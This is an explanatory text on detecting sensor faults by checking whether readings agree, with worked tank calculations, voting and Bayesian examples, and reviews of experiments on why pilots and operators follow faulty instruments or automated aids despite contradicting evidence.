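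Sometimes people can detect a fault only by comparing a reading with the wider situation. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied automatic rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places, so both the reading and its history look normal. The station usually has no second gauge, and the only sign of trouble is that neighbouring stations report rain.

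Engineers describe this kind of agreement in terms of analytical redundancy and residuals. Psychologists write about coherence (whether the indications fit together), cue congruence (whether the cues point to the same answer) and information conflict (whether some cues contradict others). The two fields also measure it differently. Engineers express a residual in centimetres or degrees, or in multiples of its normal variation, while a psychologist may make one instrument contradict the rest and record whether pilots notice. Results from one field therefore don't convert directly into the other's terms.

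### The tank calculation

Consider a larger tank than before, with a floor area of four square metres. The inflow meter reads 10 litres a second and the outflow meter reads 8. The level should therefore rise according to

expected rise = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ floor area

In 100 seconds, the tank gains 2 × 100 = 200 litres, or 0.2 cubic metres. Spread over four square metres, that raises the level by 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres. If the level gauge shows no change, the residual is 0 − 5 = −5 centimetres.

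The residual shows that there is a fault, but not where it is. The gauge may be stuck, the inflow meter may be reading 2 litres a second too high, or the outflow meter may be reading 2 litres a second too low. It is also possible that all three instruments are right and the tank is leaking 2 litres a second. Each of these faults would produce the same residual. Engineers therefore distinguish detection (establishing that there is a fault) from isolation (establishing where it is).

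Isolating the fault requires another relation between the measurements. If the tank also has a pressure sensor at the bottom, the operator can compare the level gauge with the pressure as well as with the flows, because each extra 5 centimetres of water adds about 490 pascals.

| Fault | Level against flows | Level against pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge stuck | Conflict | Conflict |
| Pressure sensor wrong | Agreement | Conflict |
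| Either flow meter wrong | Conflict | Agreement |
| Leak | Conflict | Agreement |

If the pressure has risen by 490 pascals, both comparisons fail, and a stuck gauge is the only single fault that explains this. If the pressure has stayed flat, the gauge is probably right and the fault is in a flow meter or the tank itself. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) describes how software does the same thing by comparing which residuals have exceeded their limits with a stored pattern for each fault.

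A faulty flow meter and a leak produce the same pattern here, so computation alone cannot tell them apart. A second inflow meter on the tank would help, as would checking the floor for water. Faults that share a pattern form an ambiguity group. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) reports one on an experimental robot arm for space exploration. The monitoring software could not tell a fault in the sensor at the arm's tip from a fault in the component that handles the arm's geometry, so it would mark both as faulty.

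The number of possible checks depends on how many measurements are left over after the unknown quantities have been calculated. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three connected tanks with only three sensors. The system is described by 12 equations with 10 unknowns, and the two surplus equations make it possible to build residuals. The tank without an inlet meter has no surplus, because the software needs the flow equation to calculate the inflow.

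A check also detects a fault only while the fault changes the readings. If 8 litres a second were flowing in and 8 out, the level would stay constant and a stuck gauge would leave no residual. Similarly, a blocked rain gauge gives correct readings in dry weather.

Tematelewo calls this general approach consistency-based diagnosis, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter first set out in formal logic. It requires only a description of how the system behaves when it is working. The alternative is to describe every known fault and its symptoms, as medicine does with diseases, which takes a lot of work and cannot identify a fault that nobody has described. A conflict with correct behaviour can expose such a fault, but may give little idea of what has gone wrong.

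Conflicts between readings can appear well before a process looks abnormal. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of software for running chemical processes, introduced a bias into a reactor's pressure sensor 15 minutes into a test. One statistic tracked whether the measurements kept their usual relation to one another, and another tracked how far the process had moved from its usual state. The monitor confirmed the fault within a minute, mainly because the measurements no longer fit together as usual. The other statistic responded strongly only at about 47 minutes into the test, after the control system had been acting on the wrong pressure for half an hour. Identifying which fault had occurred was harder. In 20 scenarios, the software's simplest diagnostic method ranked a true fault first in 14, though it always had one in its top three. Most of the errors involved faults with similar early symptoms,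 such as a restricted vent and a biased pressure sensor.

### How large a residual should count?

Sensors are noisy, so a residual is rarely exactly zero and the software needs a threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues set theirs based on the false-alarm rate they will accept. If the noise follows a normal curve, a threshold of 2.576 standard deviations in either direction gives false alarms on 1 percent of checks.

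Suppose the tank's residual has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A threshold of about 2.6 centimetres then gives a 1 percent false-alarm rate, which at one check a minute produces about 14 false alarms a day from a single residual. With a stuck gauge, the mismatch grows by half a millimetre a second, so it reaches that threshold after about 52 seconds. Raising the threshold to 4 centimetres would make false alarms much rarer but delay detection to 80 seconds.

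A designer can also require the conflict to persist, as the monitor on the robot arm does. If the noise in one check were unrelated to the noise in the next, three consecutive false conflicts would occur only once in a million sets of three checks. In practice, disturbances such as waves or temperature changes can last through several checks, so the improvement is smaller.

False alarms cause particular trouble when a system is trying to locate a fault. Suppose the tank is leaking, so the level reading rightly conflicts with the flow readings, but noise makes it appear to conflict with the pressure reading too. Software that assumes a single fault will blame the level gauge and rule out the leak. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that a false alarm removes correct explanations, whereas a missed conflict leaves them all open. Their system therefore draws "no conclusion" from a small residual instead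 of clearing the sensor. They also train several neural networks to predict each reading. When the predictions differ widely, the plant is probably in a condition that was absent from the training data, and the system makes no judgement.

### Two-out-of-three voting

With two gauges, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. With three, a system can accept whatever at least two of them report. *To Fuse or Not to Fuse* (2023) describes a similar method for the position sensors on flying robots. Software puts the disagreement between every pair of sensors into a grid. When one sensor fails, the values in its row and column become large and form a cross, while the others stay small. When only two sensors remain, the software has to compare each with the robot's current estimate of its own position.

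Voting can reduce misses and false alarms together, which no change of threshold can do. If each of three alarms sounds with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that at least two sound is

3q² × (1 − q) + q³

Suppose the tank from the earlier example has three copies of its alarm, each with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. At least two will sound in 99.97 percent of real events but in only 0.12 percent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks with 100 real events, requiring at least two alarms to sound produces about 100 true alarms and 118 false ones. This raises the predictive value from 4.7 percent to 46 percent.

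### How one feature changes the odds

An operator with a single alarm can get a similar improvement from one good feature. The alarm sounded 2,097 times in 100,000 checks, and 99 of those alarms were true. Suppose the flow meters show more water entering than leaving in 90 percent of true alarms but only 5 percent of false ones. Bayes' rule then gives the following results.

| Evidence | True alarms | False alarms | Probability that the alarm is true |
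|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 99 | 1,998 | 4.7% |
| Alarm, with excess inflow | 89.1 | 99.9 | 47% |
| Alarm, without excess inflow | 9.9 | 1,898.1 | 0.5% |

The feature is 18 times as common in true events as in false alarms (90 ÷ 5), so finding it multiplies the odds of a true event by 18, and not finding it divides them by about 9.5. Even when it is absent, an operator who thinks a missed overfill is 1,800 times as bad as a needless response should act, because the 0.5 percent chance of a true event is well above the 0.06 percent at which acting becomes worthwhile.

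A second feature of the same quality would raise the probability from 47 to 94 percent if present and lower it to about 9 percent if absent. These figures assume that the features are independent, meaning that among true events, and also among false alarms, finding one makes the other no more likely. If the second feature is only another display of the same flow meters, the probability stays at 47 percent. An inflow figure that software calculates from the level gauge doesn't help detect drift either, because it repeats the gauge's error.

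### A consistency index for nuclear plants

Comparing readings is hardest when everything is changing, as it does after a reactor shuts down in an emergency. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, point out that older monitoring methods were designed for steady operation. They built a system that gives each sensor a score, the consistency index C, based on its relative error ε:

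ε = |reading − true value| ÷ true value

C = (1 − ε)² if ε is 0.1 or less, and C = 0 if ε is larger

A perfect reading scores 1, a reading that is off by 5 percent scores 0.90, and one that is off by 10 percent scores 0.81. A reading that is off by more than 10 percent scores 0.

Despite its name, the index measures a reading's accuracy. It can be calculated exactly only in a simulator, where the true value is known. When the true value is unknown, the system has to estimate the index from how consistent the measurements are with each other. Choi and Lee trained a neural network to make this estimate from 21 plant measurements, taken every second for the first 15 minutes after shutdown. The network learned how the measurements normally move together in four types of accident, and what happens to them when one sensor sticks or drifts.

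In tests on simulated accidents, the estimated index stayed at or above 0.7 in all 2,152 cases without a sensor fault and fell below 0.3 in all 9,277 cases with one. Any threshold between these values would have separated the two groups, and Choi and Lee chose 0.7 because it detects faults sooner. The index took an average of 116 seconds to fall to 0.7, with averages ranging from 2.5 seconds for the easiest combination of sensor, fault and accident to almost six minutes for the hardest. Operators have about 15 minutes to diagnose an accident, according to the international guidance that Choi and Lee cite, so even the slow detections could be useful.

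However, the perfect separation overstates how well the system works. Choi and Lee picked the threshold after seeing the test results, and they left out faults that never pushed a reading more than 10 percent from the true value. Each test had only one faulty sensor, and all the data came from a simplified simulator. Choi and Lee expect that adding more types of accident could lead to false detections.

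A later paper, *A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* (Choi and Lee, 2020), describes a system that uses the index to decide which readings a diagnostic program should accept. The system treats any reading that scores below 0.7 as missing, then either replaces it with an estimate from the other measurements or reduces its influence on the diagnosis. This protects the diagnosis from a bad sensor, but if the index scores a correct reading too low, the system will discard what may be the best evidence of what is happening.

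### Agreement within groups of sensors

Ehlenbröker, Mönks and Lohweg (2016), in *Sensor defect detection in multisensor information fusion*, tested another approach in a hazardous chemicals store with 22 sensors, mostly thermometers, plus a few smoke, gas and leak detectors. The researchers arranged the sensors in 17 overlapping groups, such as all those that should respond to a fire inside. To compare a thermometer with a smoke detector, the software converts each reading to a score from 0 to 1 for how normal it is and adds a margin for measurement error.

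This system also has a "consistency index", which measures how far the sensors' margins overlap and does not use a true value. It is a different quantity from the nuclear index. The largest set of sensors whose margins all overlap forms the majority. The further a sensor lies from that majority, the more reliability it loses, and the software declares it defective when its reliability falls below 75 percent of the average for all sensors. Each new reading counts for only 1 percent of the running score, so a brief disagreement has little effect.

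The system identified a thermometer that read about 145°C in a store at about 25°C. It was worse at detecting small errors. It took 35 seconds to detect a constant error of 5°C and 75 seconds for one of 2°C, and it missed an error of 1°C. It took 10 hours to detect the fastest drift in the tests, 0.5 percent an hour, and did not detect the slowest, 0.1 percent an hour. It also did not detect random noise, because the designers had made it tolerant of noise. Ehlenbröker and colleagues did not test what happens when several sensors fail together.

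### Asking a vision-language model the same thing six ways

Some newer monitors don't have multiple physical sensors to compare. A vision-language model, which produces text from an image and a written prompt, may be the only source of a report about a satellite picture. In *Behavioural Self-Monitoring for Autonomous Earth Observation Agents*, Mousist (2026) looked for conflicts between the model's own answers. Mousist compares the method to a detective asking about the same event in different ways.

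The monitor gives the model six differently worded prompts about each heat image. Each answer must state what fraction of the image is water, land, cloud, ice or snow, cloud shadow, and cloud shadow over water. For each category, the monitor squares the difference between the answers in each of the 15 possible pairs, averages the squares and takes the square root. If land is 40 percent of the image in five answers and 60 percent in the sixth, the disagreement is 11.5 percentage points. The model has no random element in this setup, so any difference comes from the wording.

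The monitor tracks disagreement across images, so one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm. It first measures the normal disagreement on clean images. For each later image, it works out how many standard deviations the disagreement is above normal, subtracts 0.25, and adds the result to a running total that can't go below zero. If disagreement stays one standard deviation above normal, the total grows by 0.75 per image and crosses the alarm threshold of 14.54 after 20 images. The system then stops using that category of answer. Mousist chose the threshold so that a run of clean images would cause a false alarm in any category about 5 percent of the time.

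Mousist tested the monitor by adding stripes or blur to 135 images, in five steps of increasing severity. The stripes caused the monitor to suspend three of the six categories. This was clearly right for ice and snow, where the model's average error had risen from 2.7 to 20.3 percentage points by the last step. But the error for cloud also rose, from 12.8 to 15.0 points, without an alarm. Blur caused the monitor to suspend five categories, including ice and snow, even though the average error there had fallen slightly. Disagreement was therefore a useful but unreliable sign of error. The evidence is narrow, because the overlapping images came from only 15 scenes and Mousist tested one small model.

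### Faults that leave the features in agreement

The model was also wrong about land on clean images, by an average of 18.3 percentage points, yet the monitor used those images to define normal disagreement. An error that the model repeats under all six prompts creates no disagreement, however large it is.

Physical sensors can also agree while being wrong, if a single cause affects them all. This is called a common-cause failure. Three gauges of the same make may all misread in the cold, or one technician may calibrate all three against the same faulty reference. Voting among the sensors then gives false confidence. If two of the three share a fault, voting can even lead the system to reject the correct one, as has happened on airliners.

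Failures with a shared cause can matter more than independent failures, even if they are rarer. Suppose that each of three gauges is faulty 1 percent of the time. If they fail independently, two or more will be faulty at once about 0.03 percent of the time. If one in ten of each gauge's failures instead comes from something that affects all three, the probability of a wrong majority rises to about 0.12 percent, and the shared cause accounts for most of it. Adding a fourth or fifth gauge of the same kind would barely help. A pressure sensor would probably help more, because it measures the level by a different principle, provided it doesn't share the gauges' power supply or software.

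Comparing a rain gauge with its neighbours can fail to expose a fault they share. A dust storm, for example, can block several neighbouring gauges at once, and the readings from a gauge in the middle of the group then match those around it, as if the day were dry. Tematelewo simulated such clusters in Kenya and Oklahoma and tested four existing checking methods. The targets were to miss no more than 5 percent of blocked gauges and to keep false alarms to no more than 20 percent of all alarms. When working stations surrounded the cluster, at least one method usually met these targets, though often only after weeks of data. In the sparser Kenyan network, no method met them once three or more gauges had failed at the edge, where there were fewer working neighbours for comparison. Tematelewo then developed methods that judge all the gauges jointly, and two of these detected clusters better than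 the existing ones.

A single faulty sensor can also go undetected if its error resembles a real event. The power-line software recognised a sensor fault because the signals did not match a line fault at any position. A bias that partly resembled the pattern of a real line fault might pass this test, and the study left that case for future work.

### True events that look inconsistent

Consistency checks can also reject correct reports. Rain can fall at one station while another a few kilometres away stays dry, so a gauge that contradicts all its neighbours may be working correctly. Tematelewo notes that methods based on what is probable can raise a false alarm when a working system is in an unusual state, and can miss a fault when the faulty system is in a common state.

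This matters most at the start of an emergency, when a single sensor may be the first to respond. In one test by Ehlenbröker and colleagues, a smoke detector in the chemical store went off falsely while a real leak was developing. After about two and a half minutes, the software correctly declared the detector defective because no other sensor agreed with it. The gas sensor registered the leak only about two and a half minutes later, and the leak detectors took another five minutes. If the leak had produced real smoke near one detector, the software might have rejected the only correct warning. Ehlenbröker and colleagues partly allow for such delays by comparing each sensor with the current average, so the threshold falls when many sensors are in conflict. However, one early sensor among 22 hardly changes the average.

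A conflict is therefore a reason to investigate, and the minority reading may still be correct. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes checking a spacecraft's readings over time, against other sensors and against physics. It keeps immediate safety responses separate from these checks, under fixed local rules that statistical or machine-learning forecasts cannot override without an independently validated path. On the tank, this would mean closing the inlet at a critical level before working out whether the gauge was right.

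### Coherence and correspondence

In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier (2009) distinguishes coherence from correspondence. Coherence means that the indications are consistent with one another and with what should be present in the situation. Correspondence means that the judgement matches the real world. Such checks can establish coherence but not correspondence, since two stuck gauges can agree and both be wrong, and a correct gauge can contradict them both.

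Early pilots worked mainly by correspondence, judging their position and height from what they could see. Some airmail pilots followed railway tracks. A modern pilot in cloud has no such view and must check whether the instruments, the flight mode and the planned route are consistent with each other. Mosier argues that this consistency, or coherence, has become the main way pilots achieve correspondence with the world outside, and that many, perhaps most, errors of judgement in electronic cockpits come from failing to notice an inconsistency.

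Mosier's best-known example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a mode where the same setting, "-33", meant 3,300 feet a minute. The setting looked right, and only the mode was inconsistent with the plan. The mismatch was easy to miss because a glance seemed enough, but finding it required careful reading.

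Mosier also holds that pilots should be able to trust their instruments when the readings are coherent. That is reasonable if failures are rare and affect one instrument at a time, but a shared cause can undermine that trust, as in the rain gauge example. Mosier says that neither kind of competence is enough alone. Smoke or an unusual sound can reveal a fault that the electronic displays do not show, and coherent landing instruments will not alert a pilot to a truck stalled on the runway.

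## Do operators notice when the features disagree?

Software that calculates a residual compares the readings on every check, but a person has to look at both readings, know how they should be related and notice when they don't match. Psychologists have tested how well people do this in simulators where an instrument or an automated aid is wrong and the evidence against it is easy to check. Many participants still followed the faulty report. They may not have looked at the evidence, they may have looked without taking it in or explained it away, or they may have seen the conflict and not known which source to believe.

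### The juice factory

In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) asked 181 psychology students to run a simulated juice factory in which two supply tanks fed a mixing tank. On each turn, the student chose to add zero to seven gallons from each supply tank. The aim was to make 150 gallons as quickly as possible without overheating the mixing tank. The supplies could be hot or cold, so the student had to watch their temperatures. The top half of the screen showed these temperatures as colours, from deep blue to deep red, and the bottom half showed them on gauges.

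Each student practised with one display while the other was hidden. The instructions then explained the second display, said that it gave the same information, and told students to switch if they had trouble with either one. In four of the six groups, one display failed about halfway through each of three rounds. From then on it showed both supply tanks as cool, whatever their real temperature, while the other display stayed correct. The table gives the share of students who finished each round without overheating the tank.

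| Practised with | Display that failed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
| Colours | None | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Gauges | None | 66% | 62% | 69% |

Students did about as well when the unfamiliar display failed as when nothing failed, probably because they weren't using it. When the familiar display failed, most overheated the tank, even though a correct display was a few centimetres away. They improved with each round. By the third, the gap for students trained on gauges (50 percent against 70) was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

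When the colours failed, the screen showed two contradictions. First, a supply tank looked blue while its gauge read hot, so one display was wrong, but the student couldn't tell which. Second, when the student poured the apparently cool liquid into the mixing tank, the mixture got hotter. Cool liquid can't do that, so the colours had to be wrong. A student who noticed both contradictions could therefore detect the fault and isolate it.

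Youmans and Ohlsson expected that students who noticed the conflict would slow down to think about it. In a second experiment, with 36 students, they timed each decision. The average time did not differ significantly between the three turns before the failure and the three turns after it, though with only nine students in each group, the experiment could have missed a slight slowing. However, students who had practised with the failing colours added about a gallon less per decision in the second round than in the first, and about a gallon less again in the third. Smaller additions delayed the overheating, but the students then needed more turns to reach 150 gallons. They responded to a sensor fault as if it were a process fault, by running the factory more gently.

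### Warning people about the mismatch

*Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2006) tested whether pointing out the conflict helped students, as it should if they had simply failed to notice it. All 102 students were trained on the colours. For one group nothing failed, for another the colours failed, and for a third the colours failed and a warning appeared. On every turn after the failure, the warning paused the program, drew arrows between the two displays and showed a message in two places on the screen about a potential mismatch.

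| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Colours failed | 38% | 29% | 53% |
| Colours failed, with warning | 32% | 38% | 32% |

The warning did not help. Students who received it seemed to take longer over their decisions in the first round, so they had probably seen it. This effect had faded by the second round and disappeared by the third. Both groups with failing colours again poured less than the group without a failure. Youmans and Ohlsson suggest that when an action causes trouble, people try a milder version of it without analysing what went wrong.

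The students may also have had some reason to rely on the colours. The warning did not show which display was wrong, and during practice they had made 300 gallons of juice with the colours and none with the gauges. These reasons are less convincing in the third round, after two failures and many turns in which "cool" liquid had heated the tank. In an earlier experiment that the 2006 paper summarises, students had practised working out which display was faulty, but they still rarely switched.

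The size of the effect is uncertain. Among students trained on colours that then failed, 6 percent succeeded in the first round in 2005 and 38 percent in 2006, although the task was nearly the same. The students were also novices who had had a short practice session, and nothing serious happened if the juice spoiled.

### The false engine fire

Pilots know their instruments far better than these students knew theirs, and they train to cross-check them. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues gave pilots a false fire warning on simulated flights, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine when the central alerting system signaled an engine fire, even though they had been reminded while preparing for the flight that five other indicators would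 also show a fire.

The same pilots knew the right procedure, even though they had not followed it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Many of them also misremembered the evidence. They justified the shutdown by saying that several indicators had confirmed the fire, but Mosier reports that these indicators had not been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and thinks experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. The pilots described the indicators only after shutting down the engine, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the false memories formed in the cockpit or later, when the pilots had to explain their decision. Either way, a crew's sincere report that it cross-checked a warning is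 weak evidence that it did.

Pilots might have reacted the same way to any fire warning, so the experiment doesn't show that they acted as they did because the warning came from a computer. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that does have a comparison, in which 75 percent of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, against 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists. In the main experiment, pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. That may reflect the kind of pilot they were, since the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect.

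### Two-person crews

Airliners have two pilots, and the second should catch some of what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same flying task as in the study of omission and commission errors, again with accurate gauges and a fallible aid. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for problems while doing multiplication sums, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

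The second person made no significant difference. Across all the crews, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

If two people each had a 54 percent chance of following a wrong instruction (3.25 out of six), independently of each other, and either could stop the mistake, both would be fooled only 29 percent of the time. The pairs would then have followed about 1.8 of the six wrong instructions. They actually did no better than single students, which suggests that the two failed together, as sensors do when they share a cause of failure. Each may have left the checking to the other, or to the aid. The sums may also have kept the co-pilots too busy to help much. A parallel NASA simulation with professional crews found the same kinds of errors, but every crew had two members, so it could not measure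 what the second pilot contributed.

Telling students to check did not significantly reduce errors either, whether they were told in training that they must verify every instruction or saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Errors fell significantly only among students who were told in advance that people tend to make omission and commission errors with automated aids. They followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

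### Looking at the evidence and still agreeing

The juice-factory and crew experiments recorded what people did but not what they looked at, so they can't distinguish a student who never looked at the gauges from one who read them and carried on. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments that could make this distinction. They used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. Its valves and sensors can fail in nine ways, and an automated aid announces each fault and offers a diagnosis. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds, so the software records everything the operator opens.

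For each fault, the researchers had worked out which readings an operator needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and others required up to four. To verify the most complex faults, the operator also had to adjust something and watch how the system responded.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent most of a 4.5-hour session learning the system and passed a test on it. The next day, 42 of them worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The simplest version gave only a diagnosis, the next also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student agreed. The researchers told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before acting on it.

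The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Which version of the aid they had made no significant difference. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not too hard for people with this training.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the readings didn't match the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. They had kept checking the readings but appeared to have stopped paying attention to the results.

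For the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 88 more students and gave them all the most automated aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Only 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis this time, nine of whom had never seen the aid fail before. Their records and answers fell into three groups:

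| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all, but could not say correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all and could describe the contradiction | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. The flow was much lower, and the software's record showed that they had looked at it. Their answers resemble the pilots' phantom memories of a fire. The student who could describe the contradiction gave no clear reason for ignoring it.

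Manzey and colleagues call this looking without seeing. Four people is a small sample, and memory can change within a minute or two of a decision. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings, and the viewing times in the first experiment also suggest inattention. The paper cites a similar finding by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still made errors about which mode it was in.

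Across the two experiments, 29 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 16 of them had opened all the evidence against it. A supervisor who reviewed only the click records would have concluded that these 16 had checked properly. That share probably varies with the task and the training. In two earlier studies that used nearly the same simulator, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it fully.

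Operators can also fail to use evidence that reaches them through another sense. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which an aid told pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail of their aircraft. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when it was right, but fewer when it was wrong, mostly because they followed it even though the way the aircraft felt contradicted it. The effect was larger when the aid also recommended what to do.

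### Choosing between sources

Perhaps people take in the contradicting evidence but trust the computer more. Skitka tested this with written scenarios that stated the conflict explicitly. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire and should be turned off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose what to do in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied how often the computer and the gauges were right (50, 80 or 90 percent) and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

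Skitka scored each choice as +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Some individuals leaned towards one source or the other. In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear power plant, the averages were −0.01 and 0.04.

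These results suggest that people who are fully aware of a conflict seldom dismiss the gauges just because a computer contradicts them. Only one of the 11 students in the second AutoCAMS experiment appears to have done so. The AutoCAMS records also show that many people looked at the other evidence without registering what it showed, so Skitka was only partly right to conclude that people make commission errors because they don't look at it.

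Uncertainty about which source to believe doesn't explain the errors in Skitka's flying task. Every student who had the aid could say afterwards that the gauges were always accurate. They also underestimated the aid, judging that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. Yet nine of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. Students who gave lower estimates of the aid's accuracy followed fewer wrong instructions, but their estimates may have been lower because they had caught more of its mistakes.

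In the juice factory, uncertainty is a more plausible explanation. Nobody told the students how reliable each display was, so they had to work out which one had failed. Most operators are in a similar position, because real gauges aren't labeled with their reliability.

Students also preferred doing something to doing nothing in the scenarios. In the power plant scenario, one source indicated that the reactor was overheating and should be shut down, while the other showed nothing wrong. Students shut down the reactor in a little over two-thirds of their choices, whichever source indicated the problem (the average score was 0.36 when it was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges). The preference was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students tended to pull over when either source indicated engine trouble, but not if they were in a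 dangerous part of town.

This may explain some of the shutdowns in the false-fire experiment. The fire message required action and the normal indicators didn't, so a pilot who shut down the engine may have been acting more out of caution than trust in the computer. But the pilots said it was safer to leave the engine running when there were no other signs of fire, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

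### Information conflicts on the flight deck

In other experiments, pilots did respond to conflicting evidence. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007) had pilots diagnose problems from cockpit information that sometimes contradicted itself, with and without time pressure. According to Mosier's later summary, the pilots generally took longer when information conflicted, looked at more of it and double-checked more. Under time pressure they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Contradictory information made these effects worse.

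Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt (2021), in *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope With Information Conflicts*, add that the extra checking often came with less confidence in the decision. The pilots behaved very differently from the juice-factory students, who decided as quickly after the failure as before it. One likely reason is that the pilots were trained to cross-check. Another is that the pilots' task was to find out what was wrong, while the students were trying to make juice quickly and had no particular reason to look for a fault. Most operators usually work in a situation closer to the students'.

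According to Carroll and colleagues, Chen and Li (2015) gave participants several sources of information that either agreed, conflicted or left one piece out. People responded to a missing piece much as they did when everything agreed, apparently assuming that it would have agreed with the rest. An operator who does this will feel as sure about the level in a tank without an inlet meter as about the level in one whose flow meters have confirmed it.

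Pilots also get conflicting information in ordinary flying. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about conflicts over weather, traffic and navigation. Weather conflicts were the most common, typically between a certified panel instrument and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, the device that holds a pilot's charts and other flight information. Most pilots trusted the certified system because they knew more about where its information came from and considered it more accurate, reliable and up to date. Most also acted on it, partly because they were trained and required to use it, and partly because it showed the more dangerous situation.

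These are reasonable grounds for choosing, and they show that pilots often have a view about which source to believe. But pilots can report only the conflicts they noticed, so the survey provides little evidence of how often they miss one, as many participants did in the simulators.

A pilot who notices a conflict may still be unable to resolve it without knowing how each system works. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a weather display that shows rain to the left of the route and clear air ahead, but the clouds outside look darker ahead. This kind of display updates slowly, so the rain may have moved into the aircraft's path since the last update. In another example, a traffic display suddenly shows an aircraft 100 feet directly below, although no other aircraft is nearby and air traffic control has not mentioned one. It is probably a ghost, which appears when the system registers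 the pilot's own aircraft as another one.

Sometimes sources conflict because each is correct but incomplete. Carroll and colleagues describe a pilot approaching an airport that has no control tower. Another pilot radios that they are five miles to the west, but the traffic display shows an aircraft five miles to the east and nothing to the west. The other pilot may have said west and meant east, or there may be two aircraft, one missing from the display and one whose pilot has not spoken. A pilot who assumes too soon that the other misspoke will stop looking for a second aircraft.

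## Why do people miss faults in systems that usually work?

Many of the people who followed a wrong report in these experiments had correct readings on the same screen. Most had watched the system work properly many times before it failed. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people often miss faults in a system with a good record. Some concern the limits of attention, and others concern how much a person gains by checking.

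### Vigilance over time

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for events that are rare and hard to predict. In a typical experiment, a person watches a display for a long time and responds to an occasional signal. Grier et al. (2003) note that only 2 to 5 percent of the events in such experiments are signals, and that the percentage may be even lower in real work. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) reports that performance in these experiments always declines, and that most of the decline usually happens within 15 minutes, whereas Bainbridge thought people could keep watch for half an hour.

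Researchers disagree about the cause. One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources faster than the brain can restore them. Another is that people learn that they rarely need to respond to the display and turn their attention to something more rewarding.

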